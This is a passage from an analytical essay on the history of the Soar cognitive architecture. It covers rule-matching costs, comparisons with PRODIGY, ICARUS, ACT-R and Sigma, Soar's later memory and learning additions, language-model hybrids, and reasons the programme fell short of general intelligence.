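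Doorenbos solved this by disconnecting a join node from its supply of facts while the node had no partial matches waiting, and reconnecting it when one arrived. This technique, called *right unlinking*, let two of the systems pass 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. *Left unlinking* does the reverse, disconnecting a node from its partial matches while no suitable facts exist. A program can't do both to the same node at once, because the node would miss new arrivals from either side and the matcher would give wrong answers. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) presents a safe way to combine them, which let five of seven systems learn more than 100,000 rules without significantly slowing the matcher.

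Doorenbos named the combined matcher Rete/UL in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995). The cost of the best earlier matchers had grown in proportion to the number of rules. Rete/UL greatly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in all his test systems, which different people had written for various tasks. Kim and Rosenbloom cite his work as showing that a system could learn over a million rules while the match cost grew more slowly than the number of rules.

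These impressive engineering results show that a large rule base need not be slow, but they don't show how much the systems could do with their rules. Rete/UL also doesn't prevent an individual chunk from being slow to match, so it complements Kim and Rosenbloom's method but can't replace it.

### Whether match cost held Soar back

By 1996, Soar's researchers had methods for handling both rules that were slow to match and large numbers of rules that were each quick to match. For a few years before that, the utility problem had looked like a possible reason why a system built on chunking could never grow large, but these methods made that argument unconvincing. The methods had worked on different sets of tasks, though, and a large system that learned for years on varied work would have been a better test than either set.

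Slow matching also does not explain several of Soar's other weaknesses. R1-Soar never formed chunks that were slow to match, yet what it learned from one computer order was of little use for the next. A person had to supply a better description of the eight puzzle, and a faster matcher would not have helped Soar invent it.

The problem was probably worse for systems that had to act in real time, such as those controlling simulated aircraft, because one new chunk could freeze the system at a critical moment even if learning made it faster on average. Kim and Rosenbloom write that, without a bound on how much computation a learned rule could require, the only alternative had been to turn this kind of learning off. Because finding a bound took years, those systems went all that time without the mechanism that was supposed to help them improve with experience.

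Bounding the work needed to match a chunk also limited what the chunk could cover. The general grid chunk covered every six-step path because the matcher searched for the path each time, and the chunks that needed less matching work gave up some of that coverage. Chunking could remove the search from situations Soar had effectively met before, but matching a rule broad enough for unfamiliar situations might still require search.

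## Other architectures and how much they relied on search

If reliance on search held Soar back, an architecture that relied more on stored knowledge should have achieved more. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that there were around 300 cognitive architectures, at least a third of them active at the time. They studied 84 that existed as working programs and gathered information on more than 900 practical projects that used them. These projects ranged from steering robots and playing video games to modelling human error. Some architectures did only one job, such as inspecting surfaces or generating music, and only a handful explicitly aimed at general intelligence.

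These totals are a poor measure of how capable any one system was. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that a program built on an architecture usually shows only some of the abilities claimed for that architecture, and may have others that the architecture lacks. For instance, the Soar agent Rosie has a vision system that is not part of Soar.

Four architectures are close enough to Soar to compare in detail. PRODIGY routinely searches for a plan, while ICARUS searches only when its stored skills fail. ACT-R depends mainly on retrieving facts and rules. Sigma keeps much of Soar's design but replaces its underlying mechanisms.

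### Planning backwards from the goal

PRODIGY, the system in which Minton studied whether learned rules save more time than it takes to check them, is a planner that uses means-ends analysis. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with the task of drilling a hole in a metal part on a drill press. A user first writes the operators, giving the conditions and effects of each. Drilling the hole requires a part in the holder, a twist drill in the machine and a small guide spot on the part. Making the spot requires a different bit, the spot drill. Working backwards from the hole, PRODIGY arrives at six steps: mount the part, mount the spot drill, make the spot, remove the spot drill, mount the twist drill, and drill.

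PRODIGY builds a plan from both ends. The tail grows backwards from the goal, and the head is a sequence of steps that PRODIGY has already simulated from the starting situation. At each point it either adds an operator to the tail or takes one whose conditions now hold and moves it to the end of the head. When the simulated steps achieve the goal, the plan is complete. If they lead nowhere, PRODIGY backtracks before carrying out any of them.

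At each point in its search, PRODIGY chooses which goal to work on, which operator to use and which objects to use it on. Its control rules can select an option, reject it or prefer it to another. One rule, for example, selects the spot drill already in the machine and ignores any others. When no rule settles a choice, PRODIGY tries the options in an order suggested by general heuristics and backtracks if one fails, whereas Soar would treat the choice as a new problem to solve.

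Soar's designers tried to use only one learning mechanism, but PRODIGY's added a new module for each kind of learning. Some modules learned control rules, one reused the reasoning behind old solutions, and others corrected the operators or learned new ones by watching an expert. One module, STATIC, produced control rules by analysing the operators before planning began. It ran considerably faster than the module that learned from experience and usually produced better rules, though it missed some. This bears out Etzioni's prediction that analysis could sometimes replace practice. The modules did not form one broad learner, however, because Veloso and colleagues had never got more than two of them to work together.

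The clearest numbers come from HAMLET, a PRODIGY module that trained on 400 simple problems in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. The problems were small enough for PRODIGY to explore every possible plan, so HAMLET could identify which choices led to the best ones. It learned 17 rules, including one to load a package before moving the truck.

Veloso and colleagues then tested PRODIGY on 500 new problems with up to 50 goals each, although no training problem had more than two. The rules reduced the number of problems it failed to solve in the time allowed from 218 to 135. On problems it could solve with or without the rules, they made plans about 6% shorter and reduced the number of nodes explored by 17%, from 17,204 to 14,306. The rules clearly carried over to larger problems, whereas R1-Soar's chunks did not carry over from one computer order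 to the next. But PRODIGY still did most of the searching it had done without the rules, and it failed on 16 of the 25 problems with 50 goals.

### Using stored skills before searching

ICARUS gives acting priority over planning, the reverse of PRODIGY. *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving* (Langley and Choi, 2006) describes it as an architecture for agents that act in a physical setting, where there may be no time to plan every move. Its long-term knowledge consists of concepts, which it uses to recognise situations, and skills, which it stores under the goals they achieve. In each cycle, ICARUS works out which concepts apply to what it perceives, then looks for a skill that serves its current goal and can start immediately.

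If ICARUS has no skill that it can use right away to achieve its goal, it has reached an impasse and turns to means-ends analysis. Suppose block C is on B, B is on A, and the goal is to clear A. Lifting B would achieve this, but C is in the way, so clearing B becomes a subgoal. ICARUS lifts C, finds that its hand is full, puts C on the table and lifts B. It carries out each step as soon as it can, without waiting for a complete plan. This suits a changing environment, but a bad early step can force the agent to start again.

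Each time ICARUS achieves a subgoal this way, it stores the solution as a new skill. Soar and PRODIGY mostly learn rules that guide later searches, whereas ICARUS learns procedures it can carry out directly. Its procedure for clearing a block includes clearing the block above, so the same few skills work for a tower of any height.

Langley and Choi tested ICARUS on sets of ten problems, increasing from 5 blocks to 30, and averaged the results over 200 runs. By the 30-block problems, the learning version needed an average of 11.67 cycles and solved 99.5%. The version without learning needed 95.89 cycles and solved 82.6%. The gap would probably have been wider if the researchers had not limited cycles and attempts, because the version without learning gave up on many of the hardest problems.

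The 30-block problems were easier than their size suggests, because their goals involved at most three blocks, such as clearing one or stacking three in a tower. ICARUS could not learn a general procedure for building a tower from whichever blocks a user named. Matching also caused trouble, as it had in Soar. The learning version took ten times as long on 30 blocks as on 5, despite using fewer cycles, because it had to match its concepts against more objects in every cycle.

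In the card game FreeCell, learning raised the proportion of problems solved from around 50% to about 80%. But when the number of cards rose to 20, solutions often required a kind of move that simpler games had not, so the stored skills no longer fit, and the version with learning did about as much work as the version without it. It had to search again, and after that it handled 24-card games much more easily.

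People supplied the initial concepts and skills in all these tests. For the blocks problems, Langley and Choi wrote nine general concepts, one concept for each of the four goals, and four basic skills. A simulated driving task required 41 concepts and 19 skills. They acknowledged that the method did not yet cover tile-sliding puzzles, so it could not handle the eight puzzle, Soar's standard example.

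### Retrieving facts and rules

ACT-R grew out of John Anderson's work on human learning and depends the least on search of the four. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) nevertheless accepts Newell and Simon's account of means-ends problem solving as a general description of human thought, but argues that it also needs a measure of strength to explain why people's performance varies and improves with practice.

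ACT-R attaches numbers to its facts and productions. It stores facts in units called chunks, which are unrelated to the learned rules that Soar calls chunks. A fact's *activation* depends on how recently and how often ACT-R has used it, and a more active fact is easier to retrieve. Each production has a *utility*, which ACT-R adjusts according to the rewards that follow its use. When several productions match, utility helps determine which one fires.

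Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, sets out how the current versions differ:

| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers | A network of any size |
| One deliberate step | A single rule | An operator, which several rules propose, evaluate and apply |
| No rule or operator settles the next step | No report and no subgoal | An impasse and a new subgoal |
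| Source of a new rule | Two rules that fired in succession | All the reasoning in a subgoal that led to a result |
| When a new rule takes effect | Usually after ACT-R has learned it several times | Immediately |

When ACT-R fails to retrieve a fact, a buffer records the failure and a production can respond to it, but no buffer records when no production matches, so other productions can't respond to that. An ACT-R model can still search, but only if its author has written productions for doing so. Laird finds that planning and reasoning about one's own reasoning are harder to achieve in ACT-R for this reason. He leaves open whether adding one buffer to report impasses would be enough to change that.

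ACT-R's rule learning also depends on retrieval. Suppose one production requests the sum of 4 and 3 from memory, and another writes down the 7 that comes back. ACT-R can merge them into a production that writes 7 whenever the task is to add 4 and 3. Each production takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour, so the merged one saves that plus the retrieval time. The new production starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to learn it repeatedly before it replaces the original pair.

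This gradual change supports ACT-R as a model of human psychology. Laird reports that when researchers wanted Soar to match human skill learning closely, they had to modify it so that it too learned a rule several times before using it. But waiting may be a disadvantage for an agent that only needs to perform well.

Because ACT-R relies on retrieval, its supply of facts is especially important, but that supply has usually been small. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, observe that ACT-R and Soar agents normally have knowledge for a particular task and little general knowledge. Several groups tried to give ACT-R more general knowledge. One connected it to Cyc, a knowledge base with more than 230,000 concepts, and another drew on DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia.

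Chella and colleagues regard such additions as necessary but not sufficient. The large knowledge bases mostly define concepts by strict conditions, while people also classify things by how typical they seem. A whale, for example, is a mammal by definition but looks more like a typical fish. An ACT-R model can classify things by comparing them with a typical case or with remembered examples, but its author has to choose the method in advance, and adding more facts does not remove that need.

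### Soar's functions on graphical models

Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma, responds to an impasse as Soar does, by reasoning about the choice. But it is built on *graphical models*, which break a large calculation over many variables into smaller ones over a few variables each.

Suppose a function depends on three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with ten possible values. A table of every combination needs 10³ = 1,000 entries. But if *x* and *z* are connected only through *y*, it may be possible to write

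*f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*y*, *z*),

which needs two tables of 100 entries, or 200 in all. The saving grows quickly with more variables. The entries can be probabilities, or they can be ones and zeros for facts that are simply true or false, so the same machinery can handle both uncertain evidence and ordinary rules.

Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun (2017), in *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System*, call the idea behind Sigma the graphical architecture hypothesis. It holds that progress depends on combining more than three decades of separate work on cognitive architectures and graphical models. In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rosenbloom says that no existing architecture comes close to fully using the potential of graphical models to be both general and efficient.

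Speech was a useful test for Sigma because early Soar had no natural way to deal with a noisy signal. Sigma first recognised isolated words from a known speaker. The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies describes an extension that recognised *phones*, the individual sounds of speech, in continuous speech without being tied to a particular speaker. The researchers did this by adding knowledge on top of the architecture, without any new mechanisms. This supports the claim that Sigma's machinery is flexible, but it showed only that the approach was feasible, not that Sigma could compete with specialised speech recognisers.

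USC ICT's *Cognitive Architecture* page lists "initial results" for Sigma in areas from problem solving to language and emotion, and gives a target of at most 50 milliseconds per cycle for virtual humans that respond in real time. Like the older systems, Sigma was short of knowledge, and in 2017 Chella and colleagues knew of no way to connect it to a large general knowledge base.

### The same test for search and retrieval

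None of these systems became a general intelligence, whether they relied on search, like PRODIGY, or on retrieval, like ACT-R. Designers who moved towards retrieval still had to decide what a system should notice and what it could do. PRODIGY's users wrote operators, ICARUS's wrote concepts and basic skills, and ACT-R's wrote productions and facts. This is evidence that search was not the sole cause of Soar's limits, though other possible causes need their own examination.

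The evidence is limited because none of the designs relies purely on search or purely on retrieval. ICARUS uses means-ends analysis when its skills fail, ACT-R models can search if programmed to, and PRODIGY stores rules and old solutions. All four also descend from the same tradition, so they may share a weakness unrelated to the balance between search and retrieval. The wider survey adds little because most of its 84 architectures were not attempts at general intelligence.

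The architectures also differ in their aims. ACT-R's main purpose is to model people, so a model that adds slowly and makes a child's mistakes can be a success. Failure to become generally intelligent therefore counts less against ACT-R as a project than against Soar. PRODIGY's designers wanted an effective problem solver and regarded any resemblance to human thought as largely accidental. There was no common set of tasks on which to compare the architectures, and a count of unsolved deliveries cannot be compared with how closely a model matches human reaction times.

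ICARUS provides a cleaner comparison because Langley and Choi ran the same system with the same concepts and basic skills, changing only whether it could learn. On the 30-block problems, stored skills reduced the number of cycles about eightfold. But ICARUS had acquired those skills by searching, and it had to search again when FreeCell required an unfamiliar kind of move.

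## What Soar became after 1990

Newell died in 1992, but work on Soar continued. Laird's 2022 introduction to the architecture shows how far Soar had filled six of the gaps that Newell and colleagues listed in 1987. The table lists these gaps from most to least filled.

| Missing in 1987 | What Soar agents could do by 2022 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an outside environment | Control more than 20 real robots and act in many simulations | Filled |
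| Deliberate planning | Imagine the effects of actions and plan with them, given a model of what each action does | Mostly filled |
| Other kinds of learning | Learn from reward and record experiences, but not form new perceptual categories | Partly filled |
| Recovery from rules that apply too widely | Avoid some bad rules and, in one experimental system, correct beliefs about what actions do | Partly filled |
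| Acquiring new tasks | Learn games and errands from a teacher who uses restricted English | Partly filled |
| Creating representations | Little beyond what a programmer or teacher supplies | Mostly open |

A recent redesign of chunking addresses rules that apply too widely by ensuring that each new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal it came from. This removes errors made in the learning step, but a chunk still inherits any errors in the reasoning behind it. IMPROV, an experimental system from 1995, dealt with some of these inherited errors. It detected when an action's effect differed from the predicted one, then corrected its knowledge of the action.

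Laird also graded Soar on 15 abilities that he considers important for a human-like agent, about half of them from a list that Newell drew up in 1990. He gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". The "no" grades were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning in 1990, but Laird gave it a "partial" because Soar agents do not learn new tasks from scratch and their designers have to plan for learning from the start. He admits that his grades may be generous, because researchers who see an ability work on several tasks tend to credit the architecture with it for all tasks.

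### Simulated pilots

Soar's largest project in an outside environment was TacAir-Soar, begun in 1992, which flew simulated military aircraft. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) reports that it had more than 4,500 rules, which implemented over 400 operators. It later grew to more than 8,000 rules. Laird calls it and a sister system for helicopters the largest Soar systems ever built, apparently leaving out the test systems that had learned over 100,000 rules.

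*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar's role in a training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997. TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, which ran for 48 hours without a break. The plan had been for it to control more than 200 aircraft at once. It could fly most of the missions the US military flew with fixed-wing aircraft, talk to people and to other simulated pilots, and accept new orders in the air.

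The rules came from military experts and documents, which described missions and tactics as hierarchies of goals. For example, a simulated pilot might select an operator for intercepting another aircraft. No rule can carry that out in one step, so Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subgoal. Other rules then propose smaller operators within the subgoal, perhaps a turn to a new heading. A separate layer of rules reacts to new information, such as a radar contact, and can interrupt what the pilot is doing.

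Soar used the same mechanism on the eight puzzle, where an impasse typically led it to compare possible slides. In the interception, an impasse means only that the chosen operator has parts, which the experts have already specified. Subgoals can nest several levels deep without the pilot comparing any alternatives. On Newell's graph of stored knowledge against situations examined, TacAir-Soar therefore belongs far towards preparation, close to an expert system such as R1.

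Air combat left little choice about this. Unlike a puzzle board, an enemy aircraft keeps moving while a program thinks, and a pilot who spends several seconds imagining manoeuvres may find that none of them applies any more. Jones and Laird describe decisions made under severe time limits. They also had to keep the program fast because a faster program needed fewer computers, which made the exercise cheaper.

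People also did much of the perceiving for TacAir-Soar. The program received its altitude as a number, whereas a human pilot reads two hands on an altimeter dial. Other aircraft arrived as symbols already labelled with their type, range and heading. To manoeuvre, the program sent a desired speed, heading and altitude to the flight simulator, which worked out the control movements. Jones and Laird argued that expert pilots have practised these routines so thoroughly that a model of their decisions can leave them out. That is reasonable for a model of expert decisions, but it left much of the problem of dealing with an environment to the designers of the interface.

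TacAir-Soar matched radio messages against templates based on the brief codes that the military teaches its pilots. This worked between simulated pilots but failed with people because, as Jones and Laird note, no human sticks to the codes in real combat.

To test TacAir-Soar, the researchers had military experts watch its aircraft manoeuvre, fire and communicate. The experts, who could not see the program's reasoning, judged the behaviour correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert might carry out. Jones and Laird concede that this alone would be a weak test of a psychological model, but they argue that realistic instruments, controls and time pressure narrowed the ways in which a program could pass. They also found that each change made for speed seemed to make the model more like a person. The evidence is good that TacAir-Soar behaved acceptably in a demanding job, but it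 is much less certain that pilots think as it did, since two quite different sets of rules could produce the same manoeuvre.

### Changes to the architecture

Operating in a changing world also gave Soar's developers reason to change its basic design. In 1987, each context had a slot for a problem space, which Soar filled before selecting a state and an operator. In the version Laird describes, the decision procedure selects only operators. A problem space still exists in a looser sense, as the set of operators that rules propose in a given situation, but working memory need not contain an object that represents it. This weakens the problem-space hypothesis, because problem spaces used to be part of Soar's machinery as well as a description of what it did, and now they are closer to being just a description.

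Early Soar built a new state for each step and could return to an old one by selecting it again, whereas current Soar changes the existing state. This better matches how actions work in the physical world, where a robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back to the moment before. An agent can still try an action without consequences by applying it to an imagined situation in a subgoal. Soar also automatically withdraws a conclusion once the facts behind it no longer hold. For example, it withdraws a proposal to drive forward when an obstacle comes into range.

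The larger retreat was an increase in the number of mechanisms. In 1987, Newell and colleagues had built Soar on eleven hypotheses, including the claims that productions are the right form for all long-term knowledge, that a single basic representation is enough for facts, and that chunking is the general learning mechanism. Soar kept to one mechanism for each of these jobs through version 8, according to the project's website, but version 9 has several.

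#### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow them. Soar's original preferences could only rank operators. To support reinforcement learning, Soar gained a numeric preference that represents how much future reward the agent expects from an operator.

After each operator, Soar compares the value it expected with what happened. In one of the two standard methods it supports, the new value is

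*Q* + α(*r* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*),

where *Q* is the old value of the operator, *r* is the reward just received and *Q*′ is the value of the operator selected next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the value, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot values driving forward at 2, receives a reward of 1, and next selects an operator worth 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new value is 2 + 0.1(1 + 4.5 − 2) = 2.35. The robot has found driving forward a little better than it expected.

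Chunking could not make this kind of correction, so Soar never learned from practice on the eight puzzle to prefer the five-slide route to the nine-slide one. If each slide carried a one-point penalty, reinforcement learning should lead Soar to favour the shorter route.

Soar consults numeric preferences only when its other preferences leave the choice open, so a programmer can write a rule that always rejects a collision and let Soar learn the remaining choices from experience. Chunking can also turn an estimate worked out in a subgoal into a rule with a numeric preference, which later experience corrects. However, chunking, once Soar's only learning mechanism, does not work on a subgoal whose own decisions depended on numeric preferences, because it requires a subgoal that would give the same result every time.

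#### Memories for facts and events

*Semantic memory* holds facts. An agent describes part of what it wants, such as a room that contains a rubbish bin, and Soar retrieves the best match. If several facts match, Soar chooses by activation, as ACT-R does, and facts linked to what is in working memory gain activation. An agent canoeing down a river should therefore retrieve the riverside meaning of "bank".

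An agent can now store a fact such as "Fido is a dog" directly, without the complicated workaround of data chunking. Soar still cannot automatically decide which facts to store, so the agent's rules must do that, or a person can load an existing collection such as DBpedia. Keeping all the facts in working memory would be a poor alternative, because the computation needed to match rules rises sharply as working memory grows.

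*Episodic memory* holds events. At the end of every decision, Soar records its top-level state. To save space, it stores only what has changed since the last record. A robot that needs a stapler can retrieve the most recent episode with a stapler in it, then step backwards or forwards from there. An agent can also use these records to learn what its actions do, which helps it plan.

Data chunking had shown that Soar could learn facts without a new mechanism, so the addition of these memories does not prove that the uniform design could not. According to the Soar website, the group added them so that an agent could capture whatever knowledge was available while it worked, without disrupting the task. A program that must assemble a word letter by letter to remember it would probably not meet that requirement.

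#### Imagery

The last major addition to Soar was a spatial-visual system, which Laird explains with an exercise. When people imagine the word "WOW" turned upside down, most see "MOM". A program that stores the word as three symbols, W, O and W, cannot turn it, because the symbols do not contain the shapes of the letters. The spatial-visual system holds those shapes. Rules make it imagine or rotate something, and it returns symbols for the result.

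An agent can use the same system to move an imagined vehicle along a path and check for collisions, or to remember that a block still exists when a robot arm hides it from the camera. Either job would be slow and clumsy with a list of symbols. Including the system in Soar meant giving up the idea that one kind of representation can serve for everything, although Soar still makes its decisions with symbols and rules.

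Soar still creates subgoals automatically after all of these changes. In a subgoal, an agent that can't choose between two operators may now recall a fact or a past event, or simulate a movement, before it turns to ordinary lookahead.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Soar had become more like ACT-R now that it had a separate memory for facts and attached numbers to its knowledge. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, published an outline of what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have in common. They first called it a standard model of the mind, and it became known as the Common Model of Cognition. The model places working memory at the centre and connects it to perception, movement, and separate long-term memories for skills and facts.

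Laird describes the model as an abstract specification for architectures meant to think in a human-like way. It usefully summarizes where three research groups agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence about minds than three independent discoveries would be, because the three architectures come from the same tradition and have borrowed from one another. The model also leaves out what they do not share, such as automatic subgoaling, which ACT-R lacks.

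### Learning a task from a teacher

None of the new memories gives Soar the operators and goals of an unfamiliar task. In *interactive task learning*, a person supplies them in conversation while the agent works. An early system, Instructo-Soar, learned procedures this way in 1993. Its successor, Rosie, dates from 2011 and has run in simulated rooms, on mobile robots and on a tabletop arm.

To teach Rosie a game, a person explains the legal actions, the goal, the ways to fail, and any special words, such as what "captured" means in this game. In the terms of 1980, the teacher is dictating a problem space. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including river-crossing puzzles, for which a programmer had to write GPS's task environment by hand. On a mobile robot, it has learned to navigate and make deliveries. In simulation, it has learned to patrol rooms and raise an alarm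 if there is a fire. It is meant to generalise from a single lesson rather than from many examples.

This is real progress on acquiring tasks, because the person no longer has to be a programmer. But Rosie starts with a lot of hand-written knowledge about language and action, and it doesn't get far without close guidance. Laird singles out its inability to learn new abstract concepts and operators independently. He thinks Soar most lacks a way to "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and some innate knowledge into a capable agent.

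Rosie also understands only a narrow range of English. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, say that agents of this kind would not work well with people who have not learned which phrases the agents accept. Everyday instructions leave too much unsaid. "Cook the potato" and "cook dinner" use the same verb but call for very different actions, and an agent has to know a lot about kitchens to tell what either one involves. It must also connect a phrase such as "the third drawer down" to a particular drawer in front of it.

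### Rules from language models

Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary English. These models have much of the general knowledge and command of language that Soar lacks, so several groups have tried connecting them to Soar.

In 2024, Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird used a language model to formulate problems. From a plain-English description of a type of problem, the model defined a problem space, and a separate problem solver could then use weak methods to solve particular cases. They regarded the result as preliminary, but it addressed the oldest complaint about this tradition, that a person usually decides what counts as a state or an operator before the program begins.

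Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, went on to have a language model write the actual Soar rules. They tested this on the water-jug problem. In one version, a person has a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug and must measure out 1 litre by filling, emptying and pouring. The person can fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and pour again until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

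One language model writes the rules after looking up Soar's syntax and some example programs. Soar runs them, a second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the process repeats. The system keeps the best rules it has found as examples for later attempts. Yuan and colleagues report that it produced working rules more than 86% of the time. With its best rules, Soar solved the problems in an average of 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, about a thousandth as many as the baseline methods took.

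Running the rules is a sound way to catch a language model's mistakes, since Soar will not execute a rule with faulty syntax and a wrong rule tends to show up in the run. The thousandfold improvement is less impressive than it sounds. With jugs of 5 and 3 litres, only 16 combinations of water levels can arise. The best solution takes five decision cycles, so if this version is typical, the baselines needed roughly 10,000. A program that remembered which states it had visited would need far fewer.

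The language models also had the help of a collection of examples, which included pieces of existing water-jug programs and began with a complete set of rules that solved the problem, taken from standard solutions or written by experts. The 86% therefore measures how well the models could rewrite and improve solutions to a familiar puzzle. A task that nobody had programmed in Soar before would be a harder test. The experiment also does not establish what Soar contributes, because a language model that can write Soar rules can probably also write a short ordinary program to search 16 states.

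*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes closer use of Soar's design. Its system recommends films and local businesses, and calls a language model, DeepSeek-V3, when Soar reaches an impasse. For example, one rule might favour *Dune* because the user likes science fiction while another favours *The Godfather* because of its high rating, leaving Soar with no preference between them. The system sends the model the user's history, the candidates and the reason for the impasse, and prompts it to choose one and explain why. It then turns the answer into a new rule, so that Soar can resolve the same impasse later without calling the model.

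The system consults the language model when it reaches an impasse, and the impasse determines what it asks. An agent that consulted the model before every step would be slow and expensive, while this one should need it less as it accumulates rules. Hu and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets of ratings and reviews, and report that it was clearly more accurate than other recommenders.

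The learning step is weaker than ordinary chunking, however, because a language model's answer comes with no trace of the productions that led to it. CogRec takes a rule's conditions from the reasons in the model's answer, such as that the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk, but those reasons may not have determined the choice. If the answer leaves out an important reason, the rule will apply too widely, and Soar has no record it could use to detect the error.

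Hu and colleagues' example shows another difficulty. In simplified form, it is a rule that Soar should propose selecting a candidate if it belongs to a genre the user likes. But a proposal only makes that selection an option, so if the user likes cyberpunk and the list contains two cyberpunk films, Soar would still face a tie.

Lindes and Skiker give the language model a more limited role. In their design for a kitchen robot, it translates a person's words into symbols, answers questions of general knowledge, and turns the agent's symbols back into speech. A Soar agent stores the map of the kitchen and the memory of past meals, and controls the robot. It can also compare the model's answers with its own knowledge of this kitchen, or ask the person before acting. Lindes and Skiker tried the language tasks in three simple experiments with ChatGPT, but had not yet built the whole system.

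In these projects, the language model mainly supplies what programmers and teachers used to write down, including common-sense knowledge, the meaning of everyday language, and the operators of a new task. These are close to the weakest items on Laird's report card. Soar supplies rules that a person can read and test, and a lasting record of what the agent has learned. Running the same language model on the same unfamiliar tasks with and without Soar would be a fair measure of Soar's contribution.

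### Soar today

Soar is free and open source, and people have used it continuously since 1983. Laird's introduction covers version 9.6, in which the architecture runs as C and C++ code. Users write rules and never need to touch that code. On the Soar website, the project thanks DARPA and the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force for their continued support. A company, Soar Technology, was founded to bring the simulated pilots into military use.

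Much of the research is now done at the University of Michigan and the Center for Integrated Cognition, which Laird co-directs. In 2022 he listed a new project to build a single agent that learns to play many Atari video games. The group hoped it would learn far faster than programs that rely on reinforcement learning alone, because it would start with general knowledge about two-dimensional games and take simple instructions. Other groups also work with Soar. China's National University of Defense Technology produced NL2GenSym, and Sun Yat-sen University produced CogRec. Lindes and Skiker report that a Soar agent at the Center for Integrated Cognition was learning its way around simulated rooms in 2025, though the group had so far done little to connect it to a language model.

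## Why the programme stalled

Soar still runs and people still develop it, but the programme stalled in the sense that Soar fell far short of the full range of tasks that Newell and colleagues set as its goal in 1987. Its agents do one job or a family of related jobs, usually after a person has prepared them. The most general AI systems today are large language models, which came from research on neural networks (networks of simple numerical units trained on examples) rather than on cognitive architectures.

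Why Soar was not general in 1991 is a separate question from why a different approach later got further. Whatever held Soar back may also have held back every other AI project of the time, in which case it can't explain the later approach's greater progress.

In a 1991 analysis, Rosenbloom and colleagues, who designed Soar, described what it could and could not yet do in memory, decisions, goals, learning and perception. At the time, they still expected to overcome most of these limits, so hindsight can't have shaped their account.

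### Search that grows too fast

If exponential search held Soar back, its agents should have failed mainly because they ran out of time, and those that searched least should have been the most general.

Soar's speed was a problem. It made about ten decisions a second on the workstations of the day, which Rosenbloom and colleagues considered adequate for most of their tasks but too slow for any that needed a lot of search. Even at one decision per board, searching all 181,440 reachable boards of the eight puzzle would have taken five hours, and a million chess positions would have taken more than a day. Faster computers add little depth to a search. With three choices at each step, a machine 3⁶ = 729 times as fast can search only six steps deeper in the same time.

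Removing search made Soar faster at a task but no better at taking on a different one. TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots rarely compared alternatives, and they could only fly missions. R1-Soar needed little search once it had enough handwritten rules, but it still only configured computers.

Soar's designers saw search as a fallback for when knowledge runs out. Ohlsson goes further and claims that no system can solve unfamiliar problems without it. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem will make some wrong choices. After a bad outcome, it can either give up or try something else, so any agent that succeeds must act tentatively, evaluate what happens and vary its behaviour. Ohlsson regards these as the key components of heuristic search, and concludes that no experiment is ever likely to disprove the theory.

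This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that an agent has to look ahead. Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish doing a task and recovering when something goes wrong from first simulating the possibilities in subgoals. Ohlsson's argument requires only doing the task and recovering from errors. Someone who tries each key on a ring until the door opens acts tentatively, evaluates the result and varies the action, without imagining anything in advance. If every successful problem solver has to search in this broad sense, searching can't be what set Soar apart from more successful systems.

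### Problem spaces made by hand

Another explanation is that Soar could work only in problem spaces that people had built for it. If so, it should have done well wherever someone had supplied a good space, and a better space should sometimes have helped more than extra computing time. The eight puzzle fits this explanation, since a better description of the board cut the number of rules Soar needed from 112 to 61.

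A puzzle that Ohlsson describes shows how much Soar's success depends on the operators its programmer chooses. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task is to tie them together. The room contains a chair, a newspaper, an umbrella and a pair of pliers. The usual solution is to tie the pliers to one string, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. Many people miss this because they think of pliers as a tool for gripping. If the programmer gave Soar an operator for hanging a weight on a string, it would have only a few steps left to find. Without that operator or an equivalent, Soar could search forever without finding this solution.

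Some problems are best solved by describing them in different terms. *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) mentions the mutilated checkerboard, an eight-by-eight board with two opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program whose operators place dominoes faces an enormous number of arrangements, all of which fail. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Once one thinks of counting colours, no search is needed to see that the board can't be covered.

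This puzzle also weakens the case against search. The number of arrangements explodes only in the space of domino placements, so a failure that seems to come from too much search may come from a poor choice of problem space.

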